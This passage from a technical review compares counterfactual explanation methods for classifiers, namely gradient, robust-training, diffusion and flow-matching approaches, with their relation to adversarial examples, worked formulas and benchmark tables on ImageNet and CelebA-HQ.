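Another proposal distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples using the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs of faces or animals take up only a thin part of the space. Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images fall outside the manifold and so don't describe possible worlds. On this view, a counterfactual is a changed input that stays on the manifold. Goldwasser and Hooker search the short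 codes of a generative model rather than pixels, and describe the result as "in essence" an adversarial example on the data manifold.

Two kinds of attack are evidence against using the manifold as the dividing line. Browne and Swift note that adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera, so such inputs can occur in the world. Attackers can also search the manifold itself, as the natural adversarial example method does when it searches the codes of a generative model for the nearest one that changes the decision. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that this method's objective is identical to that of C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that applies growing spheres to such codes, provided that both use the same generative model and every feature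 is allowed to change.

Staying on the data manifold makes a counterfactual more plausible, but the classifier may still misclassify it. A realistic image that the classifier gets wrong is still an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, and he considers realistic but unseen inputs the most dangerous kind.

### How similar the outputs are

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For a linear classifier with weights w, both attacks move the input in the direction of w. So does the counterfactual method if it measures squared straight-line distance. With a target score of s and a weight λ on the distance (not on the target, as in the formula given earlier), the counterfactual changes the input by

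δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. DeepFool's step is the same expression with s = 0 and λ = 0.

For the invented lender, w is (0.1, −0.2) and ‖w‖² is 0.05. The refused applicant has a score of −1, so DeepFool raises their income by 2 and lowers their debt by 4, which brings the score to exactly 0. The counterfactual method's answer converges to the same change as λ approaches 0. At λ = 0.05, it changes income and debt by half as much.

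Pawelczyk and colleagues give a value of λ at which the match should be exact, but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. For the lender, their formula gives a λ of about −0.05, which would reward distance instead of penalising it. The error doesn't affect their more general result, an upper limit on how far apart the two outputs can be. In the linear case with a target score of 0, the gap shrinks as the original case gets closer to the decision boundary.

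They then tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, using logistic regression and small neural networks. Every pair of outputs was within the distance limits. They also ranked the features by how each method had changed them and calculated the rank correlation between methods, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for the neural networks.

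| Methods compared | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient counterfactual and Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Gradient counterfactual and DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient counterfactual and natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Whether a method searches the features directly or the codes of a generative model matters more than whether it is meant to explain or to attack. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches codes, is much more like the attack that also searches codes than like DeepFool, which searches features directly and is the counterpart of the gradient counterfactual method.

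However, the set-up favoured agreement because Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same distance for every method, let every feature change, and gave the two code-based methods the same generative model. Designers of counterfactual methods normally use these settings to distinguish their methods, by favouring sparse changes or fixing a person's age. The experiments also covered only tabular data and did not check whether any altered case was misclassified. They show that the algorithms are nearly interchangeable under equal settings, which could just as well mean that the attacks produce usable counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are "tricking their own models". For a lender, the answer depends on whether people who pay off debt actually become more likely to repay a loan, which can't be determined from the algorithm.

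### Explaining a robust classifier instead

One remedy is to generate counterfactuals for a classifier that small perturbations rarely fool. Developers usually produce such a classifier through adversarial training. At each step, they search for the small perturbation that most increases the classifier's error on each training image, then adjust the weights so that the classifier still assigns the perturbed image to its original class.

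In the pixel example, suppose such training leaves weights of 0.01 on only 1,000 values and sets the rest to zero. Shifting every value by one level then moves the score by 0.04 instead of 5.9. To raise the score by 3, a search has to change each of the 1,000 values by 0.3, almost a third of the full range, which is easy to see. Whether the change is also meaningful depends on which pixels the classifier still uses. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, which found that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the classifier is more robust. Qiao and colleagues describe methods that follow the gradients of robust models to make changes people can recognise.

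The objection to generating counterfactuals from a robust substitute is that they explain the wrong model. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, they describe decisions that the hospital's classifier didn't make. The hospital may also have good reason not to switch, because the substitute is often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Qiao and colleagues say that someone who wants to explain a classifier isn't allowed to modify it. They instead filter out the noise with a diffusion model, though this approach has problems of its own. More generally, Freiesleben argues that an attacker can use a substitute model because attacks often transfer from one model to another, but an explanation has to be faithful to the model in question.

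The pixel example shows how a substitute classifier can mislead even when its counterfactual is valid. Suppose the robust classifier kept 1,000 of the original weights unchanged and both classifiers gave the photograph a score of −3. Changing the 1,000 corresponding pixel values by 0.3 would bring the photograph to the original classifier's boundary as well. But those pixels carry less than 1% of the original classifier's total weight, and the counterfactual would not show that an invisible change to the other pixels could also reverse the decision.

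### Training the deployed classifier for better counterfactuals

The objection loses its force if the robust classifier is the one in use. Altmeyer and colleagues designed counterfactual training for this purpose. It generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning and uses them to correct it:

1. Draw some training cases, and pick a random target class and a real example of that class for each.
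2. Run a gradient search from each case towards its target class, and keep the intermediate steps.
3. If the search reaches the target class, compare the finished counterfactual with the real example. Adjust the classifier to give the real example a higher score for that class and the counterfactual a lower one.
4. Take the most strongly altered intermediate step in which no feature has changed by more than ε. Train the classifier to keep assigning it to the original class.

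The third step penalises the classifier for assigning counterfactuals to a class when they don't look like real members of it. As training continues, a search has to move closer to real examples to succeed, and the two adjustments increasingly balance out. The fourth step is a form of adversarial training that adds little computation, because the search has already produced the examples.

The developer can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. The method replaces the real example's value for a protected feature with the counterfactual's. A difference in age then no longer counts against the counterfactual, so the classifier has to become more sensitive to differences in the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under fairly restrictive assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature.

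They compared counterfactual training with conventional training of the same type of small neural network on four synthetic datasets, four real tabular datasets and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the results for the real data. The first two columns show how much the implausibility of the counterfactuals fell, measured first by their average distance from real cases in the target class and then by the difference between the two distributions. The third shows how much smaller the required change became when some features were protected. Negative numbers mean the result got worse, and results in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 1% level.

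| Dataset | Reduction in distance from real cases (%) | Reduction in difference between distributions (%) | Reduction in required change (%) | Valid counterfactuals, conventional → counterfactual training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | (0.2) | 34.4 | (4.0) | 99 → 68 |
| California housing | 10.7 | 63.1 | 44.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Credit card default | 10.1 | 50.4 | −18.2 | 100 → 72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7 | 24.8 | 66.0 | 100 → 94 |
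| MNIST | 6.4 | (−70.3) | −35.1 | 100 → 100 |

In the reported results, plausibility improved in most cases, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. The reduction in implausibility of up to 90% comes from a synthetic dataset of concentric circles. The classifiers also became much more robust to attack. With large enough perturbations, the accuracy of some conventionally trained networks fell almost to zero, while networks trained with the paper's method stayed fairly accurate. Accuracy on unperturbed data stayed about the same except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it dropped substantially.

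The fall in validity on Adult and credit card default is a drawback for applicants, since more than a quarter of the searches no longer found changes that would lead to the favourable decision. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training removes, by design, counterfactuals that require only small changes but are implausible, and that longer searches would raise the validity rate. Protecting age didn't always work either. On Give Me Some Credit, the classifier's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

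For the results in the table, Altmeyer and colleagues both trained and tested the classifiers with ECCCo, a method that looks for counterfactuals consistent with what the classifier has learned. The improvements were usually smaller when they trained with REVISE, which depends on a separate generative model.

The evidence for images is limited. MNIST was the only image dataset tested, and its images have 784 values each, while the invented photograph has 150,528. On MNIST, one measure of plausibility improved slightly and the other was too uncertain to interpret, but the sample images show recognisable digits after counterfactual training, unlike those from the conventional network. Counterfactual training also worked when Altmeyer and colleagues used it only for the second half of training, so a developer might be able to add it to an existing classifier. An outside auditor doesn't have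 that option, and neither does anyone who needs to explain a decision that a conventional classifier has already made.

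## Generating counterfactual images with diffusion models

Changes too small to see can reverse an ordinary image classifier's decision, so a method that explains the classifier without retraining it has to avoid them when searching for a counterfactual. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from images step by step. The classifier's gradient moves the image towards the chosen class, and the diffusion model keeps the result similar to its training images.

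### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to real images and trains a network to predict the noise. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the noisy version of a clean image x₀ as

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Take a single pixel with a value of 0.8. If αₜ is 0.64 and the noise happens to be −0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34.

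Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image, with the network's prediction ε̂ in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

If the network predicts −0.4, the estimate for the pixel is (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.725, which is 0.075 too low. The same error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate more when the image is noisier. At αₜ = 0.04, it would shift the estimate by 0.49, about half the range from black to white.

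The model therefore removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, it combines its current estimate of the clean image with slightly less of the predicted noise than before, then predicts the noise again. If α rises from 0.64 to 0.81, the pixel's next value is 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.44 × (−0.4) = 0.48.

Guidance steers these steps towards a class c. It follows from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

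The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which is the direction in which the image becomes more realistic. A classifier can supply the second, the direction in which the class becomes more probable. A guidance scale η multiplies the second term to control the strength of the steering. In practice, the program adds the gradient of the classifier's loss to the predicted noise. If brightening the pixel would lower the loss, the gradient is negative, and the predicted noise might fall from −0.4 to −0.5, which raises the clean estimate from 0.725 to 0.8.

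A diffusion model trained with class labels or captions also has its own class direction, which is the difference between its noise predictions with and without the label. Image generators use this direction to follow a prompt.

### The common recipe

Nearly all the diffusion methods for counterfactuals start with the same two steps:

1. Add noise to the factual image, but stop part of the way, so that its layout survives.
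2. Remove the noise step by step, using the classifier's gradient to steer towards the target class. Most methods also use the gradient of a distance to keep the result close to the factual image.

The second step is difficult because classifiers are trained on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones can produce adversarial noise instead of visible changes. An early method, Diff-SCM, avoided this problem by having the classifier and the denoising network share an encoder, but it only works for classifiers built that way. Later methods differ mainly in how they obtain a clean image for the classifier and how they treat the classifier's gradient.

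### DiME, DVCE and ACE

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME in 2022. Before each guided step, DiME runs all the remaining denoising steps without guidance to produce a finished image. It computes the classifier's gradient on that image, uses the gradient for one step, and discards the image. The classifier therefore processes only clean images, but the number of times the denoising network runs grows with the square of the number of steps, reaching about 1,800 for 60 steps. FastDiME, from 2024, replaces the finished image with the one-step estimate x̂₀, which is much faster but less accurate.

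DVCE, by Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, also appeared in 2022. It uses the one-step estimate too, and compares the classifier's gradient with that of a second, adversarially robust classifier. If the angle between the two gradients exceeds a limit, DVCE projects one of them onto a cone around the other. This brings back the problem of explaining a substitute instead of the original classifier. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025), the robust classifier mostly determines the counterfactual when the two gradients differ a lot. Training the robust classifier also requires data similar to the original classifier's, which an outsider may not have.

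ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2023 (not the 2025 method of the same name), uses a diffusion model to filter an adversarial attack. It repeatedly alters the image to change the classifier's decision, but adds noise to the altered image and denoises it before running the classifier. This tends to remove faint adversarial patterns, so the attack has to make changes that remain after denoising. ACE then keeps the regions that differ most from the original image and restores the rest. Luu and colleagues object that denoising can also change things unrelated to the class, such as the background style. If those changes are larger than the relevant ones, ACE keeps the wrong regions. ACE also requires a lot of computation, because every update of the attack requires a pass through all the denoising steps.

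### LDCE step by step

LDCE, a method by Farid and colleagues, uses a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. One version uses a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes the target class as a label. The other uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and takes the target class as a text prompt. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a 256 × 256 image from 196,608 values to 4,096, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid with four values at each position. A decoder turns the grid back into an image and fills in the fine detail.

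Compression alone does not prevent adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues ran a plain gradient search on the compressed image, without a diffusion model, the changes were imperceptible. LDCE therefore works as follows:

1. Encode the factual image and add noise to the code.
2. Predict the noise twice, once with the target class and once without. The difference is the diffusion model's own class direction.
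3. Use the prediction without the class to estimate the clean code, and decode the estimate into an image.
4. Run the classifier on this image and compute how its loss changes with each number in the noisy code.
5. Divide the code into patches and measure the angle between the classifier's gradient and the diffusion model's class direction in each one. If the angle is above a threshold γ, set the gradient in that patch to zero.
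6. Add the remaining gradient to the predicted noise, along with the gradient of the distance from the factual image, and take one denoising step.
7. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, then decode the result.

In the experiments, each patch was a single position in the grid, so the fifth step of the text version compares two lists of four numbers. Suppose the diffusion model's class direction at some position is (2, 1, 0, 2) and the threshold is 60°. A classifier gradient of (2, 2, 1, 0) is 48° from that direction, so LDCE keeps it. A gradient of (1, −2, 2, 0) is 90° from it, so LDCE drops it. With so few numbers, some gradients will pass by chance, because about one in five random directions in four dimensions lies within 60° of any given direction.

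The formula for the sixth step is

ε̂ = ε_without + η · (λc · g/‖g‖ + λd · h/‖h‖) · ‖ε_with‖

Here g is the classifier's filtered gradient, h is the gradient of the distance, and λc and λd are their weights. The two ε terms on the right are the noise predictions without and with the target class. The class direction doesn't appear in the formula, because LDCE uses it only to decide which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep.

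The formula also rescales g to a fixed length after filtering, so dropping patches concentrates the push towards the target class on the remaining patches without weakening it overall. If three quarters of the patches fail the check and all the gradients are equally long, the push on each remaining patch doubles.

### LDCE's results on ImageNet

Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a standard network, as the classifier. They drew each target class at random from the four classes closest in meaning to the original. The table also includes results for DVCE on the same classifier. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures realism by comparing the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images, and lower is better. The last column is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

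| Method | Flip rate (%) | FID | Total pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0 | 23.94 | 6,453 |
| LDCE without the angle filter | 98.4 | 21.70 | 12,337 |
| LDCE, class version | 83.1 | 14.03 | 12,375 |
| LDCE, text version | 84.4 | 21.00 | 11,577 |

The filter lowers the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. This isn't necessarily a loss, because some of the lost flips may have come from adversarial changes, which the filter is meant to remove but the flip rate counts as successes. The figures alone don't show how many did. Realism clearly improves only in the class version, whose diffusion model was trained on ImageNet itself. In the text version, the filter lowers FID by only 0.7.

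Filtering out gradients hardly reduced the total pixel change, and both versions changed the pixels almost twice as much as DVCE. Farid and colleagues attribute the difference from DVCE to fine detail, unrelated to the class, that the decoder fills in. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a viewer comparing the two images will find differences that the classifier's gradient did not cause.

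Farid and colleagues also compared LDCE with ACE on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes. They say that both versions of LDCE did better on nearly every measure, but their figures are more mixed. For zebras and sorrels (a type of horse), LDCE's flip rates were 88% and 81%, against 47% and 81% for two versions of ACE. But the second version of ACE had the best FID on that pair, at 67.7 against 84.2 and 82.4 for LDCE. LDCE's counterfactuals were also less similar to the factual images on all three pairs.

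LDCE is faster than its predecessors, DVCE and ACE. On the same graphics card, its text version took 156 seconds for four images, while DVCE took 210 seconds for four and ACE took 184 seconds for one. At 39 seconds per image, LDCE is still too slow for interactive use, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. Users also have to tune the noise level, the threshold and the weights on 10 to 20 examples for each dataset.

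The text version's main advantage is that no part of it needs to be trained on the classifier's training data. Farid and colleagues used it on classifiers of faces, pets and flowers without retraining anything. They expect it to do less well in specialised fields such as biomedical imaging, which public image generators may not cover well. The text version also sometimes distorted other objects in the picture.

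### Restricting where the image can change

LDCE can alter any part of the image, whereas Luu and colleagues' method, ECED, restricts changes to the region that most supports the original class. It finds this region with Score-CAM, an attribution method for images. Before the search starts, ECED spends 500 optimisation steps adjusting the decoder to the image, so that it reproduces everything outside the region accurately. It then repeatedly adds a little noise, denoises with a text prompt for the target class, decodes the result, runs the classifier, and adjusts the code along the classifier's gradient, which it sets to zero outside the region.

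Luu and colleagues prove that the trimmed gradient is always less than 90° from the full one. This is because the dot product of the two is the sum of the squares of the entries that ECED kept, which is positive unless they are all zero. A small enough step along the trimmed gradient therefore still moves the image towards the target class, but doesn't guarantee that the image reaches it. In a test on 100 images, every decision changed when the region included all pixels with an attribution above 0.5, and 95% changed when the threshold was 0.7.

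ECED's flip rates were between 98.5% and 100% on the same three pairs of ImageNet classes, again with ResNet-50. Luu and colleagues also report better FIDs for ECED than for ACE and DVCE, but this comparison is unreliable. ECED used 512 × 512-pixel images while ACE's published results are for 256 × 256, and the DVCE results they report explain a different classifier. ECED is also slow, taking about 150 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre graphics card. The times Luu and colleagues quote for ACE and DVCE match those Farid and colleagues measured on a smaller card.

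*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) also restricts the region but doesn't need to adjust the decoder to each image. It is built on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which each noisy image lies on a straight line between pure noise and a clean image. The network learns the velocity, the direction and speed of travel from the noise to the image. Adding the velocity times the remaining time to the current noisy image gives an estimate of the clean image.

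CLEAR starts from a mixture of 60% factual image and 40% noise, both in compressed form, and takes 20 steps. At each step, it compares the direction of the classifier's guidance with the velocity. If the two are more than 90° apart, CLEAR shrinks only the part of the guidance that directly opposes the velocity; otherwise it leaves the guidance unchanged. It removes about a tenth of that part at 93° and all of it from 120° upward. LDCE, by contrast, drops a patch of the gradient entirely if it fails the angle check.

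In the experiments, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average. This corresponds to typical angles of 93° to 95°, so most of the conflicts it corrects are slight. Correcting them still helped when the task was to add or remove a smile in photographs of faces. Without the correction, FID rose from 2.18 to 4.47. When Zeng and colleagues removed the opposing part completely, FID was 3.66 and the flip rate fell from 99.6% to 95.6%.

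CLEAR chooses the region with Grad-CAM, another attribution method, and updates it at every step. For smiles, it starts from the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution, keeps the largest connected area and widens it slightly. At the end, it copies every pixel outside this region from the factual image. The decoder therefore can't alter the background, but this doesn't show that the region is the right one, as Zeng and colleagues point out. If the classifier also relied on something outside the region, the counterfactual would not reveal it.

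### Staying at one noise level

*FiRe* (August 2026) adds noise to the image once, to a medium level, and then repeatedly improves the noisy image at that level instead of gradually removing the noise. Each time, a separately trained network turns the noisy image into a clean one in a single step so that the classifier can process it. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that at high noise levels the changes spread over the whole image, while low levels leave too little freedom to make the change at all.

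FiRe works on pixels instead of a compressed representation, and uses two masks to limit the changes. The first controls where changes can build up in the noisy image, and it only grows, so later steps don't undo a half-finished change. The second controls which changes appear in the clean image, and has soft edges to avoid visible seams. The steps get smaller as the probability of the target class rises. FiRe stops once that probability reaches 85%, or after 15 steps.

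Zeng and colleagues added the method's components one at a time and tested each version on the smile task. The first version uses the same one-step network but lowers the noise level gradually, as earlier methods do.

| Version | FID | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falling noise level | 31.49 | 90.3 |
| Fixed noise level | 19.13 | 95.2 |
| Fixed level with both masks | 3.97 | 99.9 |
| With adaptive step sizes as well | 3.47 | 99.9 |
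| With early stopping as well (full FiRe) | 1.98 | 99.9 |

FiRe's fixed noise level helps, but the masks improve FID more. When the noise in the mixture was reduced from 40% to 20%, the share of decisions that changed fell to 87.3%. At 80% noise, as many decisions changed as at 40%, but FID rose to 12.6.

Excluding training, FiRe took 6.37 minutes to generate counterfactuals for 1,000 face images of 128 × 128 pixels. This is about a third of the time taken by MaskDiME, an earlier method that improves on FastDiME with masks that adapt at each step. But FiRe needs a new one-step network for each dataset, while MaskDiME can reuse a public diffusion model. Training the network for these faces took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards, so a user would have to generate roughly 100,000 counterfactuals before FiRe saved time overall.

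Zeng and colleagues also used FiRe on chest X-rays to try to change a classifier's decision about whether the patient has a pacemaker. FiRe changed every decision and had an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME on the same images and classifier.

### Comparing the methods on the same tests

The most comparable results come from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs. The methods in the table below all explained the same type of classifier, a DenseNet-121 network, on 256 × 256 pixel images, using the test procedure introduced with ACE. RCSB is a pixel-space method from 2025 that restricts changes to chosen regions. For ACE, the table gives the version that penalises absolute changes. The table omits ECED because it explained a different classifier.

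| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: split FID | Smile: flip rate (%) | Age: FID | Age: split FID | Age: flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 97.0 | 18.7 | 27.8 | 97.0 |
| ACE | 3.21 | 20.2 | 95.0 | 5.31 | 21.7 | 95.0 |
| LDCE, text version | 13.6 | 25.8 | – | 14.2 | 25.6 | – |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 98.9 | 4.92 | 27.3 | 99.4 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 99.4 | 4.43 | 19.4 | 99.6 |
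| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 99.9 | 3.02 | 18.6 | 99.9 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 99.6 | 4.11 | 19.0 | 100.0 |

FID compares the counterfactuals with the factual images, so a method that returned every image unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. A method that copies most of its pixels from the factual image therefore has an advantage, even if the part it changed looks unrealistic. Split FID reduces this advantage by comparing the counterfactuals from one part of the test set with the factual images from another. On the smile task, CLEAR's FID is 84% lower than LDCE's, but its split FID is only 33% lower.

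The newest methods all have such high flip rates that this measure barely separates them, and FiRe and CLEAR are also close on realism. The same six researchers developed both, and four of them developed MaskDiME, so independent tests would be useful. In their tests on the smile task, CLEAR was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME. But they timed FiRe on smaller images, so it isn't certain whether FiRe or CLEAR is faster.

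Methods that confine changes to a small region are suited to faces, because a smile takes up little of the picture, but turning a horse into a zebra means changing the whole animal. The next table gives results for three pairs of ImageNet classes, in both directions, with ResNet-50 as the classifier. Each cell shows FID followed by the flip rate.

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
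|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 33.1; 57.8% | 46.6; 98.5% | 46.9; 99.0% |
| RCSB | 8.0; 94.7% | 23.0; 100% | 17.2; 100% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5; 99.7% | 36.2; 100% | 37.4; 100% |
| CLEAR | 24.3; 99.9% | 26.7; 100% | 21.6; 100% |

CLEAR's images are more realistic than MaskDiME's on all three pairs, but RCSB has the lowest FIDs and split FIDs throughout. RCSB's one weakness in the table is that it failed to change about one in twenty decisions between sorrel and zebra.

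The comparison in the CLEAR experiments also includes ACE and LDCE, with FIDs between 67.7 and 121.7. Those figures probably exaggerate how far behind the two methods are, because FID tends to be higher when the sample is small. All their flip rates are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 images, while the decimals in the table above suggest larger ones. DiME's flip rate was 0% on all three pairs, compared with 97% on faces. Even with small samples, this is strong evidence that success on faces doesn't carry over to other images.

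### Methods that don't need the classifier's gradient

All the methods described so far need the classifier's gradient, so they can't explain a system that only returns decisions. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs only the decisions. It first trains a flow-matching network on the codes of a generative model, with the class that the classifier assigned to each image as an extra input. Because the network receives the class separately, the noise at the start of the flow only has to represent everything else, such as the handwriting style of a digit.

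To produce a counterfactual, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the original class, which removes the information about that class. It then runs the flow forwards with the target class, which adds information about the target. A full pass in each direction would replace the class information completely and change more than necessary, so LeapFactual runs only a small fraction of each pass, checks the classifier's decision and repeats until the decision changes.

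An optional second stage continues past the point where the decision changes, by making the forward passes longer than the backward ones. Cao and colleagues call the resulting images "reliable" because they look more like typical members of the target class. They no longer make the smallest change that reverses the decision, but they may be better training data. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a galaxy classifier on 20% of a dataset and then added counterfactuals labelled with their target class. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while those from the second stage raised it to 82.4%. Training on the whole dataset gave 85.3%.

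Another test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a stand-in for a person who sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. LeapFactual changed 70.6% of the decisions after 5 rounds and 99.3% after 20, but by then the faces had also moved further from the originals. These figures are not comparable with the tables above because the images and classifiers are different. The flow-matching network also learns from one classifier's decisions, so users must retrain the network to explain another classifier.

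Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace the search with a single calculation. Their method, DiDAE, uses a general-purpose image model such as CLIP to turn an image into a list of numbers z. A diffusion model learns to rebuild the image from z and from a noise pattern that preserves details such as the background. DiDAE then approximates the classifier by a linear score w·z and moves z along a chosen direction v, such as one that corresponds to hair colour:

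z′ = z − 2 · (w·z) / (w·v) · v

The change reverses the sign of the score and keeps its size, because w·z′ = w·z − 2(w·z) = −w·z. For example, let w be (1, 2) and z be (1, −2), which gives a score of −3. Along the direction (0, 1), z′ is (1, 1), with a score of 3. Along (1, 0), z′ is (7, −2), which also has a score of 3 but is twice as far from z. Each direction gives a different counterfactual, so DiDAE can easily produce a varied set. But if a direction hardly affects the score, w·v is close to zero and the change becomes very large. Bender and Morik suspect that some edits end up outside the range that the diffusion model can turn into good images.

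Bender and Morik also measured how many flips were not just adversarial. They trained a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and counted a counterfactual as a success only if both assigned it to the target class. An adversarial pattern that depends on the first classifier's particular weights should not fool the second. The table shows the results for a blond-hair classifier that they deliberately trained on data in which hair colour was strongly correlated with gender. SCE is a slower method from 2025 that Bender developed with other colleagues.

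| Method | Non-adversarial flip rate (%) | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0 | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5 | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0 | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0 | 12.04 |

DiDAE is about 600 times faster than SCE here. SCE has a much higher flip rate, 92% against 42% for DiDAE, though Bender and Morik describe it as only slightly better. The rates for DiME and ACE are far below the 95% or more that both reached on the smile task. The classifiers and tasks differ, so this drop doesn't prove that most of the earlier flips were adversarial. A low rate can also mean that the first classifier's decision never changed, and Bender and Morik don't report those failures separately from adversarial flips.

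## Whether a counterfactual shows the classifier or the generator

A counterfactual image can look realistic, reverse the classifier's decision and still mislead the viewer about the reason. Someone comparing it with the original will assume that the classifier responds to every visible difference, but the generator may have added some of them because of how it was trained. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses to decide. A high flip rate can't establish this, because it only measures how often the changes together reverse the decision.

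### Changes the classifier ignores

Suppose a classifier detects smiles only from the corners of the mouth, and a diffusion model generates the counterfactual. Smiling people in the diffusion model's training photographs also narrow their eyes, so the counterfactual has raised corners and narrowed eyes. The decision changes, and the viewer wrongly concludes that the classifier uses both features. Copying the original eyes back into the counterfactual and running the classifier again would reveal the mistake.

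Farid and colleagues report a score called COUT, which makes this check more systematic. A program starts with the factual image, copies in the counterfactual's pixels in batches, beginning with those that changed most, and records the probabilities of both classes after each batch. COUT is the target class's average probability minus the original class's, so it lies between −1 and 1. The class version of LDCE scored 0.51 on cougars and cheetahs but −0.06 on sorrels and zebras, where the text version scored −0.21. For sorrels and zebras, many of the most noticeable differences therefore probably didn't change the decision. The score is only a rough guide, because the partly copied images don't look like real photographs and a classifier may behave oddly on them.

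A second classifier, such as DVCE's adversarially robust one, can also make it hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier being explained. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images, and it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. This is unsurprising, since two random directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost always nearly perpendicular. In the six examples they show, the pictures hardly changed when they left out the original classifier and used only the robust one. They conclude that a viewer can't attribute DVCE's changes to the classifier it is supposed to explain.

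The angles alone would not prove this. When the gradients are perpendicular and the limit is 30°, DVCE's direction combines 0.87 parts of the original classifier's gradient with 0.5 parts of the robust one, so the original has the larger share. The diffusion model probably removes most of that share as noise, while the robust gradient produces visible shapes. The evidence therefore has to come from the side-by-side pictures, and six examples are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

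LDCE has no second classifier, but it uses what the diffusion model has learned about the target class to decide which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. Farid and colleagues warn that public image generators have social biases, which may carry over into the counterfactuals. If most doctors in the generator's training pictures were men, it might turn a female nurse into a male doctor, and the viewer would wrongly suspect the classifier of using gender. LDCE could also hide a feature that the classifier does use. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, but the generator didn't associate that label with any disease, LDCE could drop that part of the gradient and leave the label unchanged in the counterfactual.

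Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another, and they do without a generator. To turn a brain scan that the classifier calls healthy into one it calls a tumour, their method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls a tumour.
2. Look up which of that scan's pixels are enough for the classification. An earlier program established this by masking parts of the scan and rerunning the classifier.
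3. Choose a small region of the healthy scan and move its pixel values step by step towards the values of those pixels.
4. Run the classifier after each step, and enlarge the region if necessary, until the decision changes.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. On the brain scans, the better of its two versions reversed 85% of decisions while staying within 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. It did better than a diffusion method and a GAN (an older type of image generator) when only small changes were allowed, but both generators succeeded more often on the skin photographs when larger changes were allowed. The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled one another far more than the original images did, so it may have made much the same change to every image.

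The pixels this method finds in its second step depend on what the program puts in place of the masked ones. *GRAIL*, a study of heart recordings and other time series, shows how much that choice can matter. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored their attribution method's faithfulness by removing evidence and measuring how the prediction changed. On synthetic data, the score was 0.872 when they replaced the removed stretches with realistic ones and −0.184 when they used a neutral filler.

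### The weakness that filtering leaves out

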